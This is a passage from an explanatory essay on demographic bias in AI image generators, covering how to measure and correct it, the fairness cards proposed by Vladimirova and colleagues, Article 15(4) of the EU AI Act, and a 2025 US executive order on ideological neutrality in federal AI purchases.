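OpenAI's stated approach in 2025 was closest to variety without a quota. It wrote that its figures don't imply a single "correct" balance, and that the model should show "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always choosing the most common group. This suits most uses of an image generator. Someone who wants four pictures of a nurse for a leaflet needs a believable selection rather than a statistical sample. The word "relevant" leaves room for context, so variety among the soldiers can come from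 age and rank. But almost any result can pass. OpenAI's measure counts a prompt as varied if even one picture in 20 differs from the rest, so a model that draws women in 5% of its pictures would pass about 64% of the time.

Only the user knows what the picture is for. A historian, a novelist writing an alternative history and a hospital trying to recruit male nurses could each need different pictures of nurses or soldiers. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute to Anthis and colleagues the related view that no single model can be fair in every context and that users and local institutions should decide what is fair, but they reply that people would still need comparable evidence of how a system behaves in each setting.

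Asking users for missing details also has practical limits. Most people don't want to answer questions about race before seeing a picture of a nurse, and when software requests pictures automatically, there may be nobody to ask. OpenAI's long-term aim is to adapt unspecified details to the user's location. That would mean fewer questions, but it could also give people in each country a narrower view of people elsewhere.

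These targets conflict less than they seem to if the system considers context first. Explicit instructions and historical facts should limit who can appear, which rules out an equal split for the soldier but leaves the choice open for the nurse. Matching real-world shares makes sense when a picture is meant to document a profession, while variety makes sense when it only illustrates one. A company can't always tell which the user wants, so it should state its default and make it easy to change.

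### How would anyone know that a correction worked?

Vladimirova and colleagues, in the August 2026 paper described earlier, argue that poor evaluation is a bigger problem than a shortage of remedies. Their conclusion about one language model depended on the kind of text they tested, and their results also varied by chance. When they regenerated the texts from the same prompts with different random choices, the highest rate of stereotyped keywords for any group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

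OpenAI's own documents also seem to contradict each other. In 2023, it reported that DALL-E 3 tended to draw women. In 2025, it reported that 86% of the individuals the model drew were men. Both can be true, because the direction of the bias can change with the prompts. The first finding relied partly on requests from early users, and the second on a set of test prompts that included occupations.

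Vladimirova and colleagues propose fairness cards, which would make such differences visible. For a commercial product, a card would also cover the layers around the model, including rewriting and refusals, and how the company will check for changes after release. Such a card would have helped with Gemini, whose failure came from the product's tuning and refusals.

One objection is that better data and training matter more than better reports. The researchers answer that without comparable tests, nobody can tell whether a change in training reduced a bias or merely moved it to other prompts. Another objection is that standard forms encourage companies to tick boxes. The researchers accept that a company could choose flattering prompts, and that a card doesn't settle which groups or harms should count. They say their case would be weaker if large studies showed that conclusions about fairness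 stay the same across prompts, sampling settings and scoring methods, and that refusals don't disadvantage particular groups.

The argument is convincing about remedies, since the same method can look effective in one test and useless in another. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole problem, because two companies could publish flawless cards and still disagree about how many of the nurses their models depict should be men.

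### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if those systems keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

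The rule covers a hiring tool that learns from decisions it has influenced, but it leaves out most of the feedback loops described earlier. Image generators usually aren't high-risk systems. A company that freezes one model and trains the next on pictures from the web may also fall outside the rule, because neither model keeps learning after release. The Act doesn't set a target distribution or a measure of bias.

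The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare but leaves people who face automated decisions without this protection for longer.

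The US government has focused on corrections that go too far. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It cites as an example an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that put historical accuracy and objectivity first and don't favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Their developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

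The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would discourage companies from reducing real racial and gender bias. The order also gives little guidance on how often a model should draw nurses as women. Choosing 50%, 87% or the share found on the web requires a judgement, and the order doesn't specify which is neutral. Its guidance on the soldier is clearer, because historical accuracy determines how the soldier should look.

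The order applies to federal purchases, not to products sold to the public. It defines the models it covers by their ability to respond in natural language, so it more clearly covers a chatbot that rewrites prompts than an image model sold on its own. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system instructions or evaluations, so a company that openly described its rewriting rules would have a better case than one that hid them.
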